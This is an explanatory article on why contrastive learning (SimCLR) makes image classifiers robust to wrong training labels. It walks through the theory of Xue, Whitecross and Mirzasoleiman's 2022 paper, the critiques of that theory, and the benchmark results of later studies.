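# Why Contrastive Learning Helps Against Label Noise: The Work of Baharan Mirzasoleiman and Colleagues

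## What question did the paper set out to answer?

An image classifier learns from labeled pictures, and in large datasets some of the labels are wrong, a problem called label noise. By 2021 several groups had noticed that classifiers cope much better with label noise if they first go through contrastive learning, a kind of training that uses the pictures and ignores the labels, but the reasons were unclear. *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, by Yihao Xue, Kyle Whitecross and Baharan Mirzasoleiman of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), set out to explain the effect mathematically. It was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022.

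### Wrong labels, and what networks do with them

Nobody can check millions of labels by hand, so people who build large datasets take shortcuts. Xue and colleagues list three: crawling the web, paying crowds of non-experts, and letting software assign the labels. A crawler may take a photograph's label from the text around it, and the text may be about something else. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the reported share of wrong labels in real datasets between 8.0% and 38.5%.

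Large networks are bad at ignoring wrong labels, because they have the capacity to learn the errors one by one. In the classic demonstration, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. A standard convolutional network still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so the network can only have memorised them, and on new pictures it scored 9.78%, no better than chance. On ImageNet, with over a million pictures and 1,000 classes, another network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and still fitted about 90% with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched on.

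But memorisation takes time. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, timed it in a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave 80% of the training images a wrong digit drawn evenly from the other nine. Test accuracy peaked at 86.3% after about three epochs (passes through the training data). At epoch 5 the network still assigned the true digit to 83% of the mislabelled images, though it had seen only wrong labels for them. By epoch 200 it reproduced 96% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had dropped to 20.0%.

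The network does well early in training because it learns the most common label for each digit before it learns the individual exceptions. In that training set, 20% of the sevens keep the label "seven", and just under 9% are labeled as each of the other nine digits. "Seven" is therefore still more than twice as common as any other label for a seven.

How the errors are distributed therefore matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a ten-class dataset has 5,000 pictures per class and 40% of the cats are mislabelled. Under symmetric noise, the 2,000 mislabelled cats are spread evenly over the nine other classes, about 222 to each. Under asymmetric noise, the errors concentrate on particular classes; in the extreme case, all 2,000 are labelled "dog". If dogs are also labelled "cat" at the same rate, the pictures labelled "cat" comprise 3,000 cats and 2,000 dogs, which are much harder to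 learn from than 3,000 cats and 2,000 assorted animals and vehicles. With ten classes, the clean label (the true one) remains the most common until symmetric noise reaches 90%, but a straight swap between two classes only has to reach 50% before this stops being true.

### Learning without the labels

Contrastive learning avoids the problem in its first stage by not using the labels. The relevant version is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues developed at Google and described in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

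SimCLR draws a batch of pictures and makes two altered copies of each. It crops a random part and resizes it, distorts the colours and applies some blur. A network called the encoder turns every copy into a list of numbers, its features, and a small extra network (the projection head) maps these to a second list on which training operates. For each copy, the training task is to pick out its partner, the other copy of the same picture, from everything else in the batch. The loss for one copy is

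loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

where s₊ is the similarity between the copy and its partner, the sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, partner included, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers.

In a batch of only two pictures, each copy has one partner and two strangers. With τ set to 0.5, the loss is about 0.34 if the partner's similarity is 0.9 and each stranger's is 0.1. If the partner and the strangers are equally similar to the copy, the loss is 1.10. Training lowers the loss by pulling partners together and pushing strangers apart. Real batches are far larger. The largest that Chen and colleagues tried had 8,192 pictures, which gave each pair of partners 16,382 strangers.

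The choice of alterations proved crucial. With cropping alone, a network can match the pairs almost perfectly and still learn poor features, probably because two crops of one photograph tend to share colours. Distorting the colours prevents the network from relying on them to match the crops.

After this stage, researchers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. They then use labels for the first time, in one of two ways. They can freeze the encoder and train only a linear head, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, or they can fine-tune, which means training all the layers further on the labelled pictures. Chen and colleagues tested the frozen version on ImageNet with its ordinary labels and got 76.5% accuracy, matching a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on labels from the start.

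So wrong labels cannot damage the features during the first stage, but two gaps remain. First, the second stage still trains on the noisy labels (the ones actually observed, right or wrong), and a fine-tuned network can memorise as much as it ever could. Second, the loss contains no information about classes. Training pushes apart two photographs of different cats in one batch, just as it does any other two different images. We still need an argument for why the features end up organised by class, and the proof in the 2022 paper starts there.

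### What was known by the end of 2021

There was already strong evidence that contrastive learning helps. In *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) asked whether existing methods failed under heavy noise because of the noise itself or because they never learned decent features. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR on the same images they would later classify, using no outside data. Then they added a new output layer and fine-tuned the whole network on noisy labels with cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which has no protection against wrong labels.

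Ghosh and Lan mainly compared their approach with DivideMix, then the best semi-supervised method. DivideMix treats training examples that the network fits poorly as probably mislabelled, drops their labels, and keeps the images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 90% symmetric noise, DivideMix reached 31.5% test accuracy. Training with plain cross-entropy reached 52.11% when the network started from contrastive pretraining and 10.1% when it started from random weights. The gain of "more than 50%" that Ghosh and Lan report is relative to DivideMix's accuracy, and the difference is about 21 percentage points.

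The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the DivideMix and random-start figures come from a smaller network. That can't account for much of the difference between 10% and 52%, because with correct labels and ordinary cross-entropy the two networks score within a point of each other (74.4% and 75.36%). A more serious qualification is that the advantage belongs to heavy noise. At 20% noise DivideMix was ahead, 77.3% to 71.98%. Under asymmetric noise, where their CIFAR-10 test swapped cats with dogs and turned trucks into automobiles, the contrastive start helped but did not beat the best earlier methods. (Their symmetric noise can also redraw the true label by luck, so a nominal 90% on ten classes means 81% wrong. Xue and colleagues always flip to a different class.)

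As a control, Ghosh and Lan also started from a network pre-trained with labels on a shrunken version of ImageNet. With correct CIFAR-100 labels, this network reached 81.51% accuracy, compared with 75.36% for the contrastive one. At 90% noise, however, cross-entropy training reached 38.9% from the ImageNet start and 52.11% from the contrastive start. Good features help in general, but accuracy on clean data and robustness to wrong labels are separate properties, and contrastive features seem to be more robust.

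Xue and colleagues knew of only one earlier theoretical result, from *Demystifying How Self-Supervised Features Improve Training from Noisy Labels* by Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), which deals with two classes and a frozen encoder. Its first theorem shows that if noise flips the same fraction of labels in both classes, and that fraction is below one half, the best linear head for the noisy labels makes the same predictions as the best one for the clean labels. As an illustration, suppose a picture with certain features is a cat with probability 0.9, and 30% of labels flip. The picture is then labelled "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it, so the more likely class stays the same.

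The second theorem gives the error rate, assuming that the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. If the classes are equally common and the clouds have width σ and centres a distance d apart, the error is 1 − Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The error is 2.3% when the centres are four widths apart and 16% when they are two widths apart.

Both theorems are useful, but neither explains much about contrastive learning. The first describes an ideal head fitted to the whole distribution of data, whereas memorisation happens on a finite training set. Cheng and colleagues argue separately that a linear head needs far fewer examples than a full network to get close to that ideal. The second theorem shows that well-separated clouds are easy to classify, which is true of clouds from any source. Xue and colleagues complained that the theory used no property of contrastive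 or self-supervised training and gave no justification for the Gaussian assumption. That seems fair, although only the second theorem uses the Gaussian assumption. Cheng and colleagues supported the assumption with plots of SimCLR features, in which the classes look like blobs with varying overlap.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, the frozen and fine-tuned encoders had almost the same accuracy at their best epoch. The fine-tuned network then memorised the wrong labels, while the frozen one's accuracy stayed steady. The group published its own paper at a 2023 conference as *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations*. In 2025, *Uniform Noise Distribution and Compact Clusters* offered another theoretical explanation, based on how wrong labels scatter over self-supervised features.

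### Strong and weak directions

Xue and colleagues proposed an explanation based on the singular value decomposition from linear algebra. A toy example with four pictures is enough to illustrate it. The second picture is a cat mislabelled as a dog.

| Picture | Clean label | Noisy label | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat (+1) | cat (+1) | 2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | cat (+1) | dog (−1) | 2 | −0.1 |
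| 3 | dog (−1) | dog (−1) | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | dog (−1) | dog (−1) | −2 | 0 |

The two feature columns form a representation matrix, F, with one row per picture. The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a direction, the singular vector, which shows how the pattern varies from picture to picture, and a strength, the singular value. The columns in this table are already at right angles, so each column gives the direction of one pattern, and the column's length is the pattern's strength. The strengths are 4 for the first column and about 0.14 for the second. The strong direction separates cats from dogs, and the weak one separates the two cats from each other. A matrix like this, with few large strengths and the rest small, is nearly low-rank.

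Suppose we now fit a linear head by least squares. It scores each picture as a weighted sum of its two features, and a positive score means "cat". The best weights on the clean labels are 0.5 and 0, so the second feature has no effect. The best weights on the noisy labels are 0.25 and 10, which give scores of 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The head has therefore memorised the wrong label and classifies the second picture as a dog.

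The model memorised the wrong label entirely through the second feature. Without that feature, the scores are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which is right for all four pictures despite the wrong label. Because the feature's values are so small, using it took a weight of 10, forty times the other one. Any penalty on large weights will suppress it. So will stopping early, since gradient descent on this problem learns along the weak direction 800 times more slowly than along the strong one. If the second column had contained 2 and −2 instead of 0.1 and −0.1, a weight of 0.5 would have been enough, and the model would have fitted the error easily.

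Xue and colleagues argue that contrastive learning produces favourable matrices. They say the learned features have one strong direction for each sub-class (a group of similar examples inside a class, such as apples within fruit), that these directions line up with the clean labels, and that all other directions are weak. A linear head trained on noisy labels therefore learns mostly the correct labels, since the weak directions make the wrong ones hard to memorise.

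## Why would a classifier on contrastive features ignore wrong labels?

In the example with two cats and two dogs, the strong direction matched the classes by construction. For real features, Xue and colleagues have to prove that it does, and their proof uses the alterations to connect the features to the classes. If cropping and recolouring two photographs of apples can give nearly the same picture, then pulling together the altered copies of each photograph also pulls the two photographs towards each other.

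### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, made this idea precise with the augmentation graph. Its nodes are all the altered copies that any picture could yield. The edge between copies x and x′ has the weight

w(x, x′) = average over original pictures of P(x | original) × P(x′ | original),

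which is the probability that a random original, altered twice, gives x and x′. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of almost zero, because hardly any photograph could produce both. Dividing each weight by √(w(x)·w(x′)), where w(x) is the total weight of the edges at x, gives a normalised matrix, Ā, which corrects for some copies being more common than others.

HaoChen and colleagues then designed a loss that recovers the structure of this graph:

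loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here f(x) is the list of features for copy x, x⁺ is another copy of the same original, and x⁻ is a copy drawn independently. The loss resembles SimCLR's but uses an average of squares instead of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

To see the link with the graph, take a matrix F whose row for copy x is √w(x)·f(x), and measure how far FFᵀ is from Ā by adding up the squared differences. Each pair of copies contributes

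w(x, x′)² / (w(x)w(x′)) − 2w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + w(x)w(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))².

The first piece doesn't depend on the features. Since w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ as partners, and w(x)w(x′) is the probability of drawing them independently, the other two add up to the loss. Minimising the loss therefore means finding the FFᵀ that best approximates Ā.

By a classical theorem, the best approximation with p features per copy keeps the p largest eigenvalues of Ā and drops the rest. For a matrix like Ā, the eigenvalues are the strengths and the eigenvectors are the directions. So the directions of F are the leading eigenvectors of Ā, and the singular values of F are the square roots of the corresponding eigenvalues, √λ. Xue and colleagues leave out the factor √w(x), which makes little difference if all copies are about equally common.

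### Two assumptions, and what follows from them

HaoChen and colleagues used the graph to show that a linear head can be accurate when the labels are clean. Xue and colleagues added two assumptions about the graph's edges to deal with wrong labels.

- **Compact sub-classes.** For any three copies j, s and t from one sub-class, the ratio w(s, j)/w(t, j) lies between 1/(1+δ) and 1+δ, for some small δ. With δ = 0.1, a copy of an apple is at most 10% more strongly linked to one apple copy than to another.
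- **Distinguishable sub-classes.** An edge between two different sub-classes has at most ξ times the weight of any edge inside a sub-class, for some small ξ.

Compactness is a much stronger requirement than any in the earlier theory. HaoChen and colleagues allow two very different images of French bulldogs to share no copies, as long as a chain of intermediate French bulldog images connects them. Compactness requires a direct link between every two copies in a sub-class, and all the links must be almost equally strong.

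Theorem 4.3 describes the resulting features. The case ξ = 0 is the easiest to follow. There are no edges between sub-classes, so Ā splits into separate blocks, one per sub-class. The largest eigenvalue of each block is exactly 1, as is standard for normalised graphs, so every sub-class gets one strong direction.

The other directions are weak because a block's squared eigenvalues add up to the same total as its squared entries. In a perfectly uniform block of n copies, each of the n² entries is 1/n, so the total is 1. The top eigenvalue is also 1, so the others must be zero. If the weights vary by the permitted factor, the total can exceed 1 by about 6δ, so no other eigenvalue in the block can be larger than about √(6δ). This bound is about 0.25 for δ = 0.01 and 0.025 for δ = 0.0001.

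A combination of the strong directions can also reproduce the clean labels almost exactly. Each leading eigenvector is nearly constant across its own sub-class and zero elsewhere, and the clean labels are also constant across each sub-class.

When ξ is above zero, edges between sub-classes disturb this picture by an amount of order K̄^(5/2)·ξ, where K̄ is the number of sub-classes. The multiplier is 316 for ten sub-classes and 100,000 for a hundred, so ξ has to be very small indeed. The general result is one singular value of order 1 per sub-class, with the rest adding up to order √δ + ξ. (Strictly, the proof bounds the sum of the λ, which are the squared singular values. This does no harm, because the next step depends only on λ.)

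### Why the head takes a vote

The linear head minimises its squared error on the noisy labels plus a ridge penalty, β times the sum of its squared weights. The solution has a simple form. Break the noisy labels into components along the directions of F, multiply each component by

λ / (λ + β),

and add the results. With β = 0.1, the head keeps 91% of a component along a direction with λ = 1, but only 9% if λ = 0.01 and 1% if λ = 0.001.

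In the cat and dog example, λ is 16 for the strong direction and 0.02 for the weak one. A penalty of β = 1 keeps 94% of the strong component and 2% of the weak one. The mislabelled cat's score rises from −0.5 to 0.45, so the head classifies it correctly.

In the ideal case, δ = ξ = 0, all members of a sub-class have the same features, so the head can't treat a mislabelled apple differently from a correctly labelled one. For every member it outputs the average noisy label of the sub-class, divided by 1 + β. The predicted class is therefore the most common label in the sub-class.

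Suppose there are four classes, and a sub-class of 100 pictures has 60% symmetric noise, so 40 pictures have the correct label and 20 have each of the three wrong ones. With β = 0.1, the head's scores are 0.36 for the true class and 0.18 for each of the others, so it classifies all 100 pictures correctly, including the 60 with wrong labels. If those 60 pictures all had the same wrong label, that label would outnumber the correct one 60 to 40, and the head would misclassify all 100.

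### How much noise the head can stand

Theorem 4.4 deals with a mathematically convenient kind of noise, in which a random Gaussian amount shifts every entry of the label table. If the noise per example has total variance σ², the average squared error against the clean labels, over n training examples, is at most

(β/(1+β))² + (σ²K̄/n) / (1+β)² + terms of order δ + ξ and σ²(√δ + ξ)/β.

The first term is the bias, which arises because the penalty shrinks the correct answer as well as the noise. For β = 0.1, the bias is 0.008. The second term is the variance left after averaging the noise within each sub-class. With ten sub-classes and 50,000 examples, it is under 0.02% of σ², whereas a head that memorised every label would have an error of σ².

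That small variance is partly due to the small number of features, not just to contrastive learning. A linear head on p features can fit noise along at most p directions, so the variance cannot exceed σ²p/n, whatever the features are. With 64 features and 50,000 examples, the limit is 0.13% of σ². Almost any 64 features would keep a linear head from memorising much, but with most of them it couldn't learn the classes either. So for a small head, the alignment with the clean labels is the valuable part of Theorem 4.3. The weakness of the remaining directions matters more when the adjustable weights outnumber the examples, as they do in fine-tuning.

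Theorem 4.5 covers flipped labels, for ξ = 0. Let α be the fraction of wrong labels, and c_max the largest share of the errors that goes to any single wrong class. The smallest and largest sub-classes have n_min and n_max members. The true class gets at least (1 − α)·n_min votes in its sub-class, and any other class gets at most α·c_max·n_max. The true class wins if the first number is larger, which rearranges to

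α < 1 / (1 + (n_max/n_min)·c_max),

minus an error term of order √δ/β. Below this threshold the head predicts the clean label of every training example.

For symmetric noise over K classes, c_max is 1/(K−1). If the sub-classes are equal in size, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1/(K−1)), or (K−1)/K, which is 75% for four classes and 90% for ten. If all errors instead go to one class, c_max is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The 90% and 50% limits match those from the earlier count of labels.

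The formula also gives a lower threshold when sub-classes differ in size. With ten classes and n_max/n_min = 2, the threshold for symmetric noise drops from 90% to 82%. This drop seems to come from slack in the proof, because each vote takes place inside a single sub-class. The size of that sub-class affects the correct and wrong counts equally, and the sizes of the other sub-classes shouldn't matter.

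### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem defines α incorrectly. The final paper and the conference slides by Xue and colleagues both define it as the fraction of wrong labels in the whole training set. The proof requires that rate to hold within every sub-class, which is how an earlier version of the paper defined α.

Suppose there are ten classes, each a single sub-class of 100 pictures, and every apple has a wrong label while all other labels are right. Only 10% of the training set is mislabelled, far below the 90% threshold, yet the head gets every apple wrong because none has a correct label. Random flipping is unlikely to cause this in a large dataset, but a web crawler that consistently misreads the text around one kind of picture easily could.

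Random flipping has its own, milder problem in small sub-classes. In a sub-class of 100 pictures, with ten classes and 85% symmetric noise, on average 15 pictures keep the true label and about 9 get each of the nine wrong ones. By chance, the most common wrong label will typically appear around 14 times, nearly as often as the true label. In a sub-class of 5,000, the expected counts are 750 and 472, and chance hardly matters.

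The error term is a bigger obstacle to applying the theorem. It is of order √δ/β, so it is negligible only when √δ is much smaller than β, whereas the slides require only that δ be much smaller than β. At δ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, √δ/β is 1. This order estimate also omits a factor of roughly √(n_max·p), which appears in the appendix by Xue and colleagues.

They put no numbers into that expression. For a dataset like CIFAR-10, if each class is treated as one sub-class of 5,000 pictures, with 64 features, symmetric noise and β = 0.1, the multiplier on the error is about 16,000. The guaranteed noise tolerance is then above zero only if δ is below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. No real set of photographs is that uniform, so Theorem 4.5 can't certify the robustness of any realistic classifier. Robustness could still hold at larger δ, because the bound is a sufficient condition and the proof assumes the worst at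 each step.

The theory also requires at least as many features as sub-classes. In the paper's experiments, the contrastive loss acts on 64 numbers per picture, which is too few for CIFAR-100, which has at least 100 sub-classes. The theorem applies to training examples, so accuracy on new pictures needs a further argument. It also assumes that training exactly minimizes the spectral loss and fits the head by squared error. The experiments use SimCLR instead, and Xue and colleagues rely on tests to show that the results carry over to cross-entropy.

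### Do copies of different photographs overlap?

The explanation so far depends on altered copies of different photographs being identical or nearly so. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. For each class, they trained a network to identify which of the class's 5,000 pictures a SimCLR-style copy came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new copies, which would be impossible if copies of different pictures in a class overlapped heavily.

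They also proved that this accuracy implies a lower bound on one of the graph's eigenvalues. If the error rate in identifying the original is τ and there are N pictures, the eigenvalue ranked d + 1 is at least 1 − 2τ/(1 − d/N). With τ = 0.005, N = 5,000 and d = 64, the sixty-fifth eigenvalue is at least about 0.99. It should be close to zero for a class that forms one compact sub-class.

HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledged that two pictures in a dataset almost never share a copy, and built their theory on the population of all possible pictures, which contains many near-duplicates. They argued that a network trained on a sample approximates the features of the population graph. Xue and colleagues cannot use this defence as easily, because their proof takes the training examples as the nodes of the graph.

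Without overlap, a low contrastive loss does not guarantee that the features separate the classes. Saunshi and colleagues show that shuffling the features among the photographs can keep the loss as low as before while reducing a linear head to near-chance accuracy. They demonstrated the problem on artificial lists of +1s and −1s, in which only the first few entries determine the class and the alterations randomly shrink the others. A small neural network reached a lower loss than a linear encoder (5.039 versus 5.134) but was much less accurate (74.1% versus 99.5%).

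Saunshi and colleagues saw a similar result with real images. They added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 picture so that no two pictures could share a copy. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer then reached a very low loss but near-chance accuracy, while a ResNet still learned good features. Contrastive learning can therefore succeed without overlap, and when it does, the network's architecture must be part of the explanation.

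Some researchers still emphasise overlap. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, point out that strong cropping can reduce photographs of different cars to similar pictures of tyres, which links the cars together. They add that too much alteration also links different classes. *Chaos is a Ladder* (2022) reports accuracy of 25% with too little alteration, and 29% with so much that 87.6% of the edges ran between classes. In the terms of the label noise proof, stronger alterations lower δ but raise ξ, so they make one assumption more realistic and the other less so.

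The most promising repair came from HaoChen and Ma (2022), who helped develop the original graph theory. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, they accept that the graph may contain a huge number of separate clusters. They argue that a real network can't represent most of the ways of dividing these clusters, so its features follow only the groupings it can represent. To test this, they measured how well networks could split CIFAR-10 into different numbers of groups, using a score that is zero for a perfect split. The average of the leading eigenvalues is at least 1 minus half this score.

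| Number of directions | Score for ResNet-101 (HaoChen and Ma) | Implied average eigenvalue, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.97 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.163 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.459 | 0.77 |

HaoChen and Ma emphasise the rise in the score, which supports their claim that the network can't find 300 well-separated groups. For label noise, the eigenvalues are more informative. If CIFAR-10 had ten compact and distinguishable sub-classes, the leading 300 eigenvalues would average about 0.03. An average of 0.77 fits the assumptions only if there are well over 200 sub-classes.

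That is a bigger problem for the theorem than for the voting argument. If the 50,000 training pictures form 250 sub-classes of 200, with 80% symmetric noise, the true class still gets about 40 votes in each sub-class, against about 18 for any other class, so it would nearly always win. No theorem in the paper covers this case with only 64 features, but the vote needs groups that are large and mostly of one class, a much weaker condition than near-perfect uniformity.

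## What do the experiments show, and have later tests agreed?

The theorems apply only to a linear head on a frozen encoder, but in most of their experiments Xue and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network, which changes the features during training. To explain why pre-training also helps in that case, they examined the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its parameters, instead of the features.

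### Early training as a linear problem

Suppose a network starts from parameters W₀. As long as the parameters stay close to W₀,

outputs at W ≈ outputs at W₀ + J(W − W₀),

where J is the Jacobian at the start. J has one row for every class score of every picture and one column for every parameter. The changes W − W₀ act as the weights of a linear model, and J takes the place of the representation matrix F.

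As with the linear head, gradient descent learns slowly along weak directions. With squared error, a direction a tenth as strong takes about a hundred times as long to learn. If the network needs weak directions to fit the wrong labels, it will memorise those labels late. This argument is an analogy with the linear head, not a theorem. The approximation fails once the parameters have moved far from W₀, so it doesn't rule out memorisation later in training.

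Xue and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-32, a small image network. They computed its Jacobian on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures, once after SimCLR pre-training and once with random weights. They then trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels flipped. Pre-training had made the small singular values much smaller. The randomly initialised network's loss on mislabelled pictures fell sharply within a few epochs, which means it was already memorising them. The pre-trained network took much longer to memorise them and reached a far higher test accuracy in the meantime.

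Slow memorisation doesn't fully explain the robustness, because the network must also learn the right labels. It does so with frozen features because the strong directions align with the clean labels, but there is little evidence of the same alignment for the Jacobian.

The clean labels of 1,000 pictures in ten classes form a list of 10,000 numbers, of which 1,000 are ones and the rest zeros, so the list's squared length is 1,000. According to the paper's appendix, the ten strongest directions of the Jacobian capture a part of length 10.063 after pre-training and 10.014 without it, which is 101.3 and 100.3 in squared terms. A prediction that gives every class the same score for every picture already captures 100, so the ten directions contain almost no information about which picture belongs to which class.

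Ten directions may be too few. The network has ten outputs, so each feature direction appears ten times in the last layer's part of the Jacobian, once per output. The ten strongest directions could all come from a single pattern in the features, such as the average that all pictures share, which would give almost exactly 10. It would take about a hundred directions to show ten separate classes. Xue and colleagues plotted the alignment of many more directions and saw no considerable improvement there either. They leave open how much the slight improvement contributes. So far, the Jacobian evidence explains why a pre-trained network is slow to memorise errors much better than why it learns the right classes.

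### The benchmark results of 2022

For the main comparison, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 with SimCLR for 1,000 epochs, replaced the projection head with a new classification layer, and fine-tuned everything on noisy labels. They averaged three runs. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried three methods designed to resist wrong labels:

- **ELR** (early-learning regularisation) adds a term to the loss that pulls the network's predictions towards a running average of its own earlier ones, which it made before it began to memorise.
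- **Mixup** trains on weighted blends of two pictures, with their labels blended in the same proportions.
- **CRUST**, an earlier method by Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, selects a subset of examples whose labels are probably clean.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent under symmetric noise. In each cell, the first number is for a random start and the second for a contrastive start.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 80% noise | CIFAR-100, 20% noise | CIFAR-100, 80% noise |
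|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUST | 85.3 → 86.5 | 33.8 → 77.9 | 62.9 → 63.0 | 18.5 → 34.8 |
| Mixup | 89.7 → 90.8 | 40.7 → 74.8 | 64.0 → 64.4 | 15.1 → 30.3 |
| ELR | 90.6 → 91.3 | 69.5 → 77.7 | 63.6 → 64.7 | 23.4 → 35.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | not given → 88.8 | not given → 72.0 | not given → 63.5 | not given → 36.7 |

At 20% noise, pre-training adds about a point or less. At 80% the gains are much larger, and on CIFAR-10 even ordinary fine-tuning after pre-training beats every method that starts from random weights. Ghosh and Lan had found the same pattern a year earlier. Under 40% asymmetric noise the gains are mixed. CRUST gains 9 points on CIFAR-10, but mixup gains only about one point on either dataset, and ordinary fine-tuning after pre-training (83.5% on CIFAR-10) does worse than ELR starting from random weights (86.6%).

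Xue and colleagues argue that pre-training gives robust methods a better starting point. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, ELR, CRUST and mixup all improve on ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 all three fall short of it, ELR by 0.8 points, CRUST by 1.9 and mixup by 6.4, so the benefit there comes from the pre-training alone. CRUST's large gain on CIFAR-10 may also come partly from relabeling, because in the pre-trained version the group first fine-tuned for about 20 epochs and then replaced the labels of a random half of the examples with the network's own predictions.

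In the published version, Xue and colleagues report average gains at 80% noise of 27.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.58 on CIFAR-100, but averaging the three differences in each column of the table gives 28.8 and 14.7. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

A ResNet-34, which has 46 times as many parameters as the ResNet-32, did far better. With mixup after pre-training, it reached 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.4% on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, compared with 74.8% and 30.3% for the ResNet-32. Xue and colleagues take this as support for the theory, since the proof assumes that the contrastive loss is minimized and larger networks can get closer to that minimum. But they give no result for a ResNet-34 without pre-training, and a larger network would probably do better on CIFAR-100 anyway. The ResNet-34's CIFAR-100 accuracy at 80% noise was even higher than every ResNet-32 result at 20%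 noise, so the smaller network must have limited accuracy for reasons unrelated to the labels.

The group also tested the method on real label errors, using 66,000 pictures in 50 classes from WebVision, a dataset collected from Google Images and Flickr. Pre-training raised mixup's accuracy from 71.38% to 76.34% and ELR's from 76.26% to 79.52%. Ordinary fine-tuning after pre-training reached 71.84%, lower than CRUST and ELR reached from a random start. That makes sense if pre-training helps mainly under extreme noise.

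### Freeze the encoder or fine-tune it?

The theorems concern how well a linear head recovers the clean labels of training images. When Xue and colleagues trained linear heads on frozen SimCLR features, this accuracy moved closely with accuracy on new images, particularly under heavy noise. They also compared frozen encoders with fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning usually reached higher test accuracy, but it overfitted if training went on for long, most severely at 80% noise.

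It is hard to know when to stop training without clean data. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) strengthened the case for freezing the features. It fitted an ordinary linear head to frozen features without correcting for the noise. The tests used CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR datasets labeled by human annotators, whose mistakes are more systematic than randomly generated errors. In CIFAR-N's "Worst" set, 40.21% of the CIFAR-10 labels are wrong.

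On the Worst labels, two in five of which are wrong, a linear head trained on frozen contrastive features from a ResNet-50 reached 87.85% accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy fell to 65.00%. With clean labels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 92.54% to 94.11%.

Their results with symmetric noise come close to a direct test of the voting argument. For ten classes, the vote should go to the true class until 90% of the labels are wrong. The linear head on contrastive features scored 92.48% with clean labels, 89.11% at 80% noise, 83.89% at 85% and 10.08% at 90%. A head on raw pixels also collapses at 90%, because the labels then contain no information. The small loss before that point is more informative about contrastive learning. Between clean labels and 80% noise, accuracy fell by 3.4 points with contrastive features, 8.1 with features trained on ImageNet's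 labels and 14.6 with raw pixels.

Zhu and colleagues also offered a theoretical bound on the extra error of a classifier trained on noisy labels. The bound doesn't use strong and weak directions, and it has two parts. One is the share of pictures for which the noisy labels don't favour the true class clearly enough. The other shrinks with more training examples and grows with the complexity of the classifier. They estimate that the noisy labels favour a wrong class for at most about 4% of pictures in the Worst set, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. On this account, a simple head on informative features is robust because it has too little capacity to memorise much, and low-rank features would help but aren't necessary.

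Contrastive pre-training can slow memorisation even without freezing. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% label noise. With only 25 epochs of SimCLR pre-training, the network reached a higher accuracy than one trained from scratch and then overfitted more slowly. This agrees with the Jacobian account, although they did not measure the Jacobian.

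### Does the pre-training have to be contrastive?

The main experiment by Szczecina and colleagues tests ordinary training from random weights, which the 2022 table does not include. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on the same pictures it would later classify, fine-tuned it for 10 epochs with no protection against noise, and repeated everything with five random seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 80% noise, accuracy was 27.28% from scratch and 57.16% after SimCLR pre-training. Part of that difference may be due to training speed, since networks trained from scratch take longer to reach their peak accuracy and 10 epochs is short.

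They also tried Barlow Twins, which makes the features of two altered copies of a picture agree and discourages different features from duplicating one another. Unlike contrastive learning, it does not push the features of different pictures apart. It reached 51.12% in the same test. On CIFAR-100 with 80% label noise, it reached 30.89%, compared with 22.95% for SimCLR and 9.74% for training from scratch.

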